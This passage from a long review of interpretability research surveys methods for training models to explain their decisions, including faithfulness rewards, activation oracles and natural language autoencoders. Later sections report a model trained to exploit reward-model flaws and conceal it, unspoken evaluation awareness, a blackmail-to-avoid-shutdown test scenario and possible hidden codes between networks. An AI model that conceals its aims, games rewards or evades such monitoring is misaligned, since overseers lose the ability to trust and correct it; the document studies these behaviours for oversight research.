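| Composite score | 11.35 | 40.22 |
| Overlap with people's reasons (BLEU-4) | 0.41 | 0.19 |

On ordinary inputs, the two explainers matched the classifier's answer almost equally well. The extra terms helped when the hidden state was altered, though an agreement of 26.84 is still low. (VQA-X has 3,129 possible answers, so an explainer that guessed would hardly ever be right.)

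Bandyopadhyay and colleagues interpret the fall in BLEU-4 as the trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility that arises when a classifier doesn't decide as people do. Their experiment is a suitable test for this trade-off because it changes only the explainer's training.

The full method had a higher composite score than training on people's reasons alone for all 12 combinations of classifier and task. The swaps and the weight term usually helped, but in two combinations a simpler version with only the first two terms scored higher. It scored 45.23 against the full method's 25.06 for the FLAVA classifier on memes, and 68.89 against 63.83 for VisualBERT on e-SNLI-VE.

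The price in overlap with people's reasons also varied a great deal:

| Classifier and task | Composite score | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MFB, memes | 18.16 → 52.65 | 0.59 → 0.58 |
| VisualBERT, VQA-X | 11.35 → 40.22 | 0.41 → 0.19 |
| FLAVA, VQA-X | 41.51 → 44.94 | 0.45 → 0.07 |

The first explainer became much more faithful by this measure and lost almost none of its overlap with people's reasons. The last lost most of its overlap and gained about 3 points in faithfulness. If overlap fell because the explainer was now reporting an unfamiliar way of reasoning, the largest drops in overlap should come with the largest gains in faithfulness, but they don't in these results.

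A simpler explanation is that the extra terms sometimes damage GPT-2's writing. One of its outputs reads "This answer bathroom is a bathroom because A toilet sits along the back wall." The wording would overlap less with a person's, even though the reason is ordinary.

Two annotators' ratings of 150 explanations of predictions by the classifier Qwen-VL fit this. On a scale where 2 meant fair and 3 meant good, the full method averaged 2.79 for fluency, compared with 3.09 for training on people's reasons alone. For relatedness, meaning how well the explanation justified the classifier's prediction, it averaged 2.49, compared with 2.29. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues conclude that the extra faithfulness reduces perceived usefulness only slightly. But ratings like these can't show whether the reasons were true of the classifier, and the annotators didn't use the explanations for any task.

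### The words after "because"

For the VQA-X question "Is a storm going on?", Qwen-VL answered "yes". The explainer trained only on people's reasons wrote "the answer is in the sky above the clouds", and the one trained with all four terms wrote "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call the second explanation faithful because it gives Qwen-VL's answer, and more diagnostic because it suggests that Qwen-VL relied on the picture's lack of colour rather than on dark clouds.

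That would be a valuable discovery if true, but the researchers didn't check it, though doing so would have been easy. They could have added colour to the picture to see whether the answer changed, or shown the classifier black-and-white pictures of calm weather and counted how often it reported a storm.

The explainer could also have picked up the words from people. It learned from them what to write after "because", and some of them may have mentioned black-and-white pictures when answering other questions. The hidden state probably also records that a picture has no colour, whether or not the classifier uses this to decide about storms. The explainer could therefore have combined a true fact about the picture with the classifier's answer, as the bird explainer did when it described a red eye.

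None of the faithfulness scores above would detect this, because they compare only labels. "Yes because of the dark clouds" would have scored the same. In another case, the reference explanation described a meme as antisemitic. The explainer agreed with the classifier that the meme was offensive but gave negative stereotypes about Muslims as the reason, which also counts as full agreement.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also give a proof that, under certain conditions, the explainer becomes a "causal abstraction" of the classifier, meaning that matching changes to both models have matching effects. The proof assumes an idealised case in which the part of the explainer that writes the text passes on the hidden state without loss.

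Even if those conditions held, the proof would not show that the explainer's words mean what a reader takes them to mean. For example, the explainer could write "black and white" whenever the classifier relied on dark clouds. The aggregator could learn to decode the phrase that way, leaving the second, third and fourth terms as low as before. Only the first term ties the words to their ordinary meanings, and it comes from people who never saw how the classifier decided.

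Information about the label could also travel in numbers that no reader sees, because the aggregator receives scores for the whole vocabulary, including words that GPT-2 doesn't write. Jacovi and Goldberg described a similar risk for highlighted words, which can carry a code unrelated to their meaning.

Two of the paper's other checks come closer to testing the stated reasons. In one, an edit to a meme changed the classifier's label, and the explanation changed too. This is a single example, and the explanation could have changed only because the label did.

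In the other, a language model ranked the explanations from three versions of the explainer by how well they fitted VisualBERT's label and its LIME scores. The best explanation normally received 2 points, the next 1 and the worst 0. The full method averaged between 1.01 and 1.15 on the three tasks, compared with 0.87 to 0.98 for training on people's reasons alone. This check is better evidence because it covers what comes after "because", but the difference in scores is small. The check also depends on LIME's scores being right, and an explanation could move up the ranking just by naming the right label.

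### Training on the results of experiments

The bank could replace the officers' letters with reports of experiments. It would rerun its model on each past application with one fact changed and record the result, such as "With a different postcode, the decision would have been 'grant'." It would then train the explainer to produce that sentence from the original application. Two models that refuse the same applicant for different reasons would now produce different training sentences.

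Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with language models as both targets and explainers. They used an existing analysis method to answer a question about the target and trained the explainer to generate the same answer. There were three types of question:

- **What does a feature represent?** A feature here is a pattern in the target's activations that appears with a certain kind of input, such as the names of cities. The explainer receives the pattern in place of a word and describes what the inputs have in common.
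- **What happens under activation patching?** The target reads "Paris is the capital of" and predicts "France". The researchers then patch in activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the output will change, and to what.
- **What happens if part of the input is removed?** The target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "Hint: B". The explainer has to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

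Only the second and third types use interventions on the target. For the first, language models wrote the training descriptions after looking at examples of text in which each feature was active. Some of those descriptions were poor. The researchers read 100 of the explainer's answers with the lowest possible mark, and attributed about 44% to bad reference descriptions and about 27% to clear errors by the explainer. For example, the reference description for a feature active on phrases such as "rather than" mentioned computational terms, while the explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts. Activation oracles, a more general kind of explainer, also put activations into words.

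### Whether a model explains itself best

Li and colleagues tested whether a model can explain itself better than another model can explain it. They kept the target model frozen and trained a copy of it to give the explanations, so the model "explaining itself" is a separate model that started with the target's weights. In the intervention experiments, the target was Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba. An answer counted as an exact match only if it correctly said both whether the output changed and what the new output was.

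| Explainer | Replaced activations, exact match | Removed hint, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made by far the largest difference. Without it, Qwen3-8B predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although roughly half the hints did change it. After training, the copy of the target did better than the other model on both questions.

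Li and colleagues attribute the copy's advantage partly to "privileged access" to its own internals, but their results for describing features suggest that much of the advantage comes from receiving activations in a familiar format. A related model or a good translation can provide that as well. When the target was Llama-3.1-8B, a trained copy scored 76.2 out of 100, while its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. A much larger Llama model scored only 63.9, but it reached 74.1 when the researchers first trained an adapter to translate the target's activations into the larger model's.

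For the hint question, by contrast, the explainer sees only the text and no activations. The copy may have done better there because it processes the question much as the target does and can partly work out what the target would answer. A copy also needed less training. After training on 0.8% of the available features, the Llama copy had reached 71% of its final score for describing new features, while Qwen3-8B had reached 35% of its own.

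An explainer of this kind is most useful when the experiment whose result it predicts takes a lot of computation. One that is 83.4% accurate at predicting the effect of removing a hint is of limited value to someone who can remove the hint and run the target again. Replacing activations at every position and layer takes far more runs, so researchers could use quick predictions to decide where to look. Li and colleagues write that people must check such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

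The explainer also answers only the question it receives, so it won't mention the hint unless someone asks about it. An applicant is worse off than the researchers here because she doesn't know which questions to ask about the bank's model.

### Fine-tuning a model on explanations built for it

In two other studies, a single model both made the decision and explained it. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained two sizes of Tulu-2, an openly available language model. The model had to judge whether a tweet was positive or negative, label pairs of sentences, and identify the topic of a news headline.

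To build an explanation, the researchers blanked out each word in turn and measured the effect on the model's answer *ŷ*:

influence of word *w* = *p*(*ŷ* | full text) − *p*(*ŷ* | text with *w* blanked out)

The word with the largest influence became the explanation. If the model classified "I hate waking up early" as negative, that word might be "hate". The researchers wrote the explanation in three styles: naming the word, rewriting the text with the word blanked out, and replacing the word with one that should change the answer, as in "I love waking up early." They then trained the model on 50,000 of these explanations, mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples so that it would not lose its other skills.

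For evaluation, they edited the text as the explanation indicated and counted it as faithful if the model's answer changed. This test is hard to pass, since blanking out "hate" might lower the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.70 without changing the answer. For the larger model, even the constructed explanations that named or blanked out a word passed only 30.4% of the time on tweets. With only two possible answers, no other single word could have done much better, so 30.4% is roughly the ceiling for the original model.

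Across the two models, three tasks and three styles, training raised scores in 15 of 18 combinations. The larger model's score for naming a word in tweets rose from 14.0% to 25.5%. The largest drop was in the larger model's score for replacing words in sentence pairs, which fell from 24.3% to 19.2%.

The gains on unfamiliar tasks were smaller. After learning to name influential words in tweets, the larger model improved by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on headlines. Training in the other two explanation styles did not reliably help on new tasks. On tweets, however, a model trained in one style tended to improve in the others. For example, learning to name influential words helped it rewrite a tweet so that the answer changed.

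Training such a model can also change its decisions. In Doi and colleagues' results, the larger model's accuracy on sentence pairs fell from 81.4% to between 65.3% and 70.3%, depending on the style. One style also reduced its accuracy on headlines from 81.5% to 59.7%. The paper nevertheless reports no significant drop in accuracy. If training makes a model less confident in its answers, removing a word may change them more easily, which would raise its faithfulness score without improving its explanations.

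That can't account for all the gains, because the other two styles left accuracy on headlines almost unchanged, yet faithfulness on headlines rose with all three styles. But the training also changes the model, so the one giving the better explanations is not quite the one whose decisions needed explaining. A separate explainer avoids this problem because the bank can train it without changing the target model.

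### Rewarding explanations that mention what mattered

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, didn't build example explanations. They rewarded the model's own attempts, a method called reinforcement learning. They first inserted something into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. Let *I* be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if it didn't, and let *M* be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

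*r* = 1 if *M* = *I*, and *r* = 0 otherwise

The model therefore earned a reward for mentioning an insertion that had changed the answer or for leaving out one that hadn't. It wrote 16 explanations for each question, and training raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average. The researchers chose the data so that about half the insertions had changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would earn only 0.5 on average.

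Some insertions were random words, and others were opinions favouring a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on e-SNLI and on a collection of questions about social situations. They tested the models on new questions from the same two collections, and on ComVE and StrategyQA, which were not used in training. The score is the correlation between *I* and *M*.

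| Model and type of insertion | Familiar collections, before → after | Unfamiliar collections, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

If half the insertions mattered and the model mentioned half of them, a correlation of 0.691 would mean that it correctly mentioned or omitted the insertion about 85% of the time. A correlation of 0.246 would mean about 62%, and 0.070 about 54%, hardly better than chance. So training on opinions carried over to unfamiliar questions very well for Qwen and moderately for Llama, while training on random words barely did.

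Opinions are probably easier because they come from a short list of templates and always appear in the same place. A model could learn to look for them there, while a random word can be anything and appear almost anywhere.

Training on one type of insertion did little to improve performance on the other. The clearest sign of transfer was that Llama's score on random words rose from 0.048 to 0.178 after training on opinions. The paper's discussion attributes the 0.178 to transfer from random words to opinions, but its table gives only 0.057 for that.

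Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. Qwen's replies on random words had a correlation of 0.552 with the truth. But the models trained this way did not mention the influential insertions when they explained their answers. Apparently, they had to be rewarded for disclosing an influence as well as trained to detect it.

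However, the researchers worked out which insertions mattered before training the model and did not update those labels afterwards. Some labels may have become wrong as training changed the model. The researchers acknowledge that part of the improvement could come from the model's decisions changing to match the old labels. A bank that applied the same reward to a separate explainer would not have this problem, because the model being explained would be frozen and would always respond to each change in the same way.

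### What the reward leaves unmeasured

Like the correlational test, the reward depends only on whether the inserted word, or a variant of it, appears in the explanation. One question asked whether a bicyclist riding down a road was fixing his bike. Qwen answered "no", but it switched to "maybe" when the prompt added that a colleague had chosen that option. Before training, it justified "maybe" by pointing out that the text didn't mention repairs. After training, it gave nearly the same justification and then added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct."

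That explanation earned the full reward, but a reader would take it to mean that Qwen had worked out the answer and happened to agree with the colleague. The reader couldn't tell from it that Qwen would have answered differently if the colleague had said nothing.

A reward that checks one factor at a time can penalise a true explanation. Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone who has high debts or lives in certain postcodes, and both are true of an applicant. Changing only her debts or only her postcode wouldn't reverse the refusal, so by the rule *M* = *I* the letter should mention neither, although together they are the whole reason for the decision. To discover this, the bank would have to change both facts at once. With 20 facts there are 190 pairs to try, and more than a million combinations in all.

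The reward also doesn't cover factors that nobody varies. If the bank experiments only with debts and postcodes, an explainer can learn to report those two perfectly and still invent everything it writes about savings or employment. Cheah and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that an explainer that is truthful about one kind of factor will be truthful about others. The bank should therefore reserve some kinds of change for testing. Otherwise a high score may mean only that the explainer is accurate about the kinds of change used in training.

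None of these rewards measures whether the explanations help anyone. Doi and colleagues leave that question to future work, and Cheah and colleagues collected no ratings from people. Their trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence. The researchers warn that shorter explanations may leave out context people need to supervise a model. An explainer can earn the full reward with a single sentence naming the factor that changed the decision. That may be all an applicant wants to know, but an officer deciding whether to overrule the refusal would probably need more.

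## Explainers trained to read the model's internal state

Rewards of this kind require someone to decide beforehand which factors to vary. Other explainers take the target model's activations and describe what they contain, so they can mention things that nobody thought to test. But the contents of an activation are only evidence about why the model made a decision. The bank's model reads the whole application, so its activations probably contain the applicant's postcode whether or not the postcode affects the result.

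In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 correctly continues sentences such as "When Alice and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with "Alice". Munigety found fifteen patterns in its activations that each responded strongly to one particular name, so a description of the activations could truthfully mention them. Yet GPT-2 still preferred the right name on 98% of test sentences after Munigety removed all fifteen. Patterns more specific to a name also tended to have less effect on the output (a correlation of −0.56). GPT-2 is small and the task is artificial, but any network can contain information that it doesn't use.

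### Asking an activation oracle

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built theirs by further training copies of the target models, as Li and colleagues did with their explainers.

The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, one placeholder symbol for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" As the oracle processes the prompt, software adds the target's activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the placeholder, near the start of the network:

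*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing *v* by ‖*v*‖ keeps its direction but gives it a length of 1, and multiplying by ‖*h*‖ then makes the added vector as long as the oracle's own activation. Without this step, activations with large numbers would outweigh everything else in the prompt.

The training questions have answers that the researchers already know from the text the target was reading:

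- **Instructions.** The target has been told to talk like a pirate, for example, and the oracle answers questions about the assistant's tone.
- **Classification.** The oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true.
- **Surrounding text.** The oracle receives activations from a short stretch of text and predicts up to 20 tokens before or after it. (A token is a word or piece of a word.)

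The third task needs no labels, so any collection of text can supply examples. The full training set had about a million examples, and training one oracle for an 8-billion-weight model took only ten hours on a single high-end chip.

An oracle could do well on all three tasks by recovering the text from the activations and using it to answer. A harder test requires information that is in the target's weights but not in its input. Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to play Taboo, a guessing game in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never writes it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. On a second task, in which the target follows a hidden instruction, it scored 59% against 52%. On two of three such tasks, the oracle matched or beat the best method that used only the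 target's text.

They also tested models that had learned invented biographies. A biography might say, for example, that Maria Silva's favourite food is pizza. The input was only "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to name her favourite food. Oracles for three openly available models answered about 14% of such questions correctly, compared with 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles therefore recovered some information that was not in the text, but most of their answers were wrong. The target models may account for some of the errors, since they could answer open questions about the biographies over 80% of the time but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

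The wrong answers are hard to spot because the training did not teach the oracles to express uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues found that the oracles often gave an answer even when their confidence was low. A bank that asked an oracle "Did the postcode matter?" would get a fluent reply whether or not its confidence was high.

### Turning an activation into text and back

Oracle training also requires activations whose contents somebody already knows. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic removed that requirement by introducing the natural language autoencoder, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses its input and one that rebuilds it. In a natural language autoencoder, the compressed form is English text.

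The first network, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* and writes a text *z*. The second, the reconstructor AR, receives only *z* and produces a list of numbers meant to match *h*. Both start as copies of the target model, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. Training minimises

*L* = E‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

where E is the average over many activations and over the texts that the verbaliser might write for each. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

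FVE = 1 − *L* / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives a mean squared error of 0.50, and rebuilding from text gives 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Training has two stages. The first prepares the verbaliser, which otherwise writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers cut passages at random points, recorded the target's activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 read each passage and describe what a language model would use to predict the next words. They then trained the verbaliser to write that description from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the description. This usually gave a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4.

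The second stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no descriptions from Claude. For the openly available models, each step works as follows:

1. The verbaliser writes several texts for the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each text into a list of numbers, and the text earns the reward −‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖².
3. Training makes the texts with above-average rewards more probable.
4. Ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor so that its outputs move closer to *h*.

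A KL-divergence penalty also discourages the verbaliser from producing unreadable text. Such a penalty normally grows as a model's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the one it started as. By the end of training, the fraction of variance explained was between 0.6 and 0.8. The texts had also become more informative on five tests that resemble simulatability, in which a grader used them to recover known facts or predict the target's behaviour. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification test.

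### What the reconstruction loss leaves out

The loss compares two lists of numbers, and the text affects it only by carrying information from one network to the other. The formula doesn't require *z* to be readable or true. In early runs without the first stage, some verbalisers ended up writing garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

The two networks might also have developed a private code behind readable sentences, as Jacovi and Goldberg feared for highlighted words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes should have broken a code that depended on exact wording, but reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is good evidence that the reconstructor relies mostly on the text's ordinary meaning, but it doesn't show that this meaning accurately describes the activation.

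The first stage gives the texts their style and much of their subject matter. In this stage, as *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out, Claude is only guessing what a model might be thinking about when it reads a passage. Denamganaï (2026) reports in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that Zhang and Turner tested how much those guesses matter by training one autoencoder from ordinary descriptions and another from deliberately implausible ones, using the same 7-billion-parameter target model.

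| First-stage descriptions | Variance explained after training | Claims judged plausible after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Implausible | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims. Reinforcement learning had also lowered the ordinary version's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%. These percentages are rough, because a language model judged the claims and plausible claims can be false. But a training signal that strongly favoured true descriptions should have pulled the second autoencoder much closer to the first.

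### Editing the text to change the output

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and see whether the target behaves differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The model normally follows it with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbaliser's text for the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had prepared the rhyme before writing the second line.

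The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout that text. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction, Δ. Then they added this direction to the target's activation at the end of the first line:

*h* → *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number *α* sets the strength of the change. When *α* was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

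This is stronger evidence than a description alone, because changing the described content changed the output. However, the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added direction may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A hidden instruction included a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers edited descriptions to state that even numbers brought a penalty, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of direction. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

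A successful edit also does not test the rest of the description. The text that mentioned the rabbit included the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt.

For this reason, the researchers use the descriptions mainly to suggest explanations that they can test in other ways. In one case, they gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature influences an output, also found that the earlier answer had more influence than the tool's result.

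In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the answer began, often before the question contained any plausible clue to it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The descriptions didn't prove either explanation, but they helped the researchers decide what to investigate.

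### Unspoken signs of a test

Language models sometimes write that a situation looks like a test, and they may behave differently when they do. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 also represents a situation as a test when it doesn't write that it is one. Nobody can observe this directly, so they changed conditions that ought to raise or lower evaluation awareness and checked whether the explainer's descriptions changed accordingly.

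For each transcript, the researchers generated descriptions at 50 random positions in the model's response. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found a reference to a test in at least one of the 50. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares tests with real use. In a test of destructive coding, descriptions of the model's internal state indicated that it suspected a test in 16% of transcripts, although it never wrote that it did. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website. Descriptions also indicated suspicion in two of 50 transcripts from internal coding sessions, but both were conversations about designing tests.

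The researchers then kept the tests the same and changed the model's activations. They computed a direction from the difference between prompts that described a test and matching prompts that did not. Adding this direction increased measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it reduced awareness on all of them. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic. For example, a formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

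The three results agree, but they have another possible explanation. The verbaliser started as a copy of the target, so it could recognise a benchmark's style from an activation that merely contains the question. It might then write "evaluation" even if the target had not made that connection. This could account for the first and third results. The second is harder to explain this way because the researchers changed the activations directly. But the second result shows only that the verbaliser can report such a signal when somebody adds it, not that the signal was already there.

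The percentages also depend on the counting rule. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the rule would count about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss cases. In a simulated scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the descriptions revealed awareness of the test less often than the model's own writing did. Even descriptions taken right beside the text where the model wrote that it suspected a test did not mention the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

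### An audit with a planted aim

An audit offers a firmer check because researchers can give a model a hidden aim and so know the correct answer in advance. In one audit, they used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 flaws that all reward models supposedly shared, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

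The investigator was an automated agent built on another Claude model. It could question the target and, in some conditions, use an autoencoder or search the target's training data. To win, it had to report that the target had learned that reward models have certain known flaws and was exploiting them, not just list the target's odd habits.

Anthropic reports that agents with an autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for inspecting activations. In a typical win, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, read descriptions of the response, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases".

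The improvement is large, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The set-up also helped, because the autoencoder read a layer close to where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model flaws. An autoencoder that read a later layer did not produce the telling phrases. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued. The autoencoder raised the win rate of agents that could search all of the target's training data. It did not help agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, where they often found the documents about the fictional study almost immediately.

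The verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so it had the same documents in its weights. Its remark about reward models could have come from there, with the activation serving only as a cue. Millicent Li and other researchers found that systems of this kind often report their own knowledge instead of the target's, as Denamganaï notes. This may not matter to an auditor, who wants to uncover the hidden aim by any route, but it would matter a great deal to someone using the description to explain a particular answer, because the verbaliser could mention the aim even when the aim had played no part in that answer.

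### Why false details survive

The invented line about a white jacket is a confabulation, a specific claim that is false but fits the context. To study such claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions of activations from ordinary passages of text. A smaller Claude model then extracted the claims that could be checked against each passage, graded how specific they were and judged whether they were true.

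False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training, though most were related to the passage. Broad claims about the subject were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. For a passage about Korean history, a description might correctly identify the royal dynasty but add a source that the passage never mentioned. Only 7.6% of claims from Zhang and Turner's ordinary autoencoder seemed plausible, which suggests that false claims can be a severe problem, at least with a small target model.

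Such false details can survive because the reward applies to the whole text, so a false detail stays if the rest of the text is enough to reconstruct the activation well. A false detail may even improve the reconstruction. For example, the name of the wrong king still points the reconstructor towards the right dynasty, and may do so better than no name.

Measurements by Denamganaï indicate that a single false claim can add very little to the reconstruction error. In one released autoencoder, the reconstruction pointed about 22 degrees away from the true activation, and making one claim in the text false widened that angle by an average of 0.06 degrees. For two lists of numbers scaled to length 1 and separated by an angle *θ*, the squared error is 2(1 − cos *θ*), so it would rise from about 0.1456 to 0.1464, or by half a percent. Training to reduce this error would therefore do little to remove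 such a claim.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested two ways for a reader to pick out the true claims. The first is to check for repetition. They generated descriptions at the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. But neighbouring activations come from almost the same text, and the same verbaliser describes them all. If it tends to associate Korean history with a particular source, it can make that mistake at all ten positions.

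The second is deletion, which removes one claim at a time and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Removing a true claim did more damage on average than removing a false one. However, removing a false claim related to the passage did more damage than removing an unrelated false one, so a false claim can look useful if it is on topic. The results were also too noisy to judge individual claims.

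The researchers could grade only claims about the passage, which anyone can verify by reading it. So neither check has been validated on claims about what the model is planning or why it chose an answer, which readers would most want to verify. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* proposes changing the reward, the likely cause of the false claims. Even if this reduced false claims about the passage, claims about the model's reasoning would remain unverified.

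### Identifying an activation without describing it

A text can identify one activation among many and still describe it wrongly. A witness who calls a car "the dented red Ford" may identify the only dented red car in the street, even if it is a Toyota. Denamganaï argues in a draft dated October 2026 that reconstruction rewards text for identifying the activation in this way. Training with this loss never compares true and false descriptions of the same activation.

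The experiment used an autoencoder for the language model Qwen2.5-7B and 40 real conversations. For each conversation, Denamganaï took the verbaliser's text as the true description and compared it with rival texts. The reconstructor acted as the judge. It turned each text *c* into a list of numbers, and the text's score was the cosine similarity between that list and the real activation:

score = cos(AR(*c*), *h*)

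In one case, the original described a question about trademark compliance, and a rival changed only the word "trademark" to "copyright". A second language model wrote these rivals, and a third step checked that their meaning had changed. Other rivals swapped a word without deliberately making a claim false.

| Rival text | How often the original scored higher |
|---|---|
| Description of another conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
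| Original with one word swapped mechanically | 48.0% to 50.9% |
| Original with one claim made false | 60.2% |

Guessing between two texts would give 50%. The last result comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so it could be due to chance. When the reconstructor had to match a text to one of the 40 activations, it did about as well with the false versions (94.9% correct) as with the originals (95.0%).

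Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor did badly because the verbaliser hadn't written the rivals, by having the second language model rewrite the originals without changing their meaning. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards that of another conversation, so unfamiliar wording doesn't seem to be the main problem. Still, the reconstructor was more sensitive to how a text was worded than to whether one of its claims was true. Even a light rewrite increased the error by an average of 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as making a claim false.

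The experiment's weakest assumption is that the verbaliser's own text is true. Verbalisers confabulate, so the claim that was changed to make the rival text may already have been false in some of the originals. In those cases, the reconstructor had to choose between two false texts. If half the original claims were false and it chose at random in those cases, it would have needed to pick the true text about 70% of the time in the other half to reach 60.2% overall. That would be much better than 60.2%, but still a poor result for an auditor.

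The test is also better evidence about training than about human readers. A person given the original description would see the word "trademark" and immediately reject "copyright". The danger is that the verbaliser could write "copyright" in the first place and the reconstruction score would barely change. Denamganaï describes the reconstructor as a generous stand-in for a human reader because it trained with the verbaliser and the test compares its output with the real activation. But a person can also read the conversation and use knowledge of the world, and the score accounts for neither.

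Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report more favourable evidence in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave verbalisers combinations of activations that no single text had produced. For example, they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". If descriptions follow the contents of an activation, the description of this combination should mention "queen".

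Across four models, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the expected word, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The expected word might have appeared simply because "woman" suggests "queen", so the researchers looked at cases where the activation for the third word alone never led to a mention of the expected word. In these cases, the combination still produced it in 77% to 82% of descriptions.

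This result is hard to explain if the verbaliser only summarises the input, because there was no input to summarise. It doesn't contradict Denamganaï's result, because naming the right word for a combination of three words is closer to getting the theme right than to getting every detail of a long conversation right. The two experiments also measured different things, one the verbaliser's text and the other the reconstructor's scoring of that text.

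Denamganaï suggests adding true and false descriptions of the same activation to the training, with a reward for telling them apart. This requires knowing which descriptions are true. Researchers can check claims about the input against the conversation, but for claims about plans or motives they would have to create the internal state themselves, as they did with the planted aim.

### What an oracle fails to report

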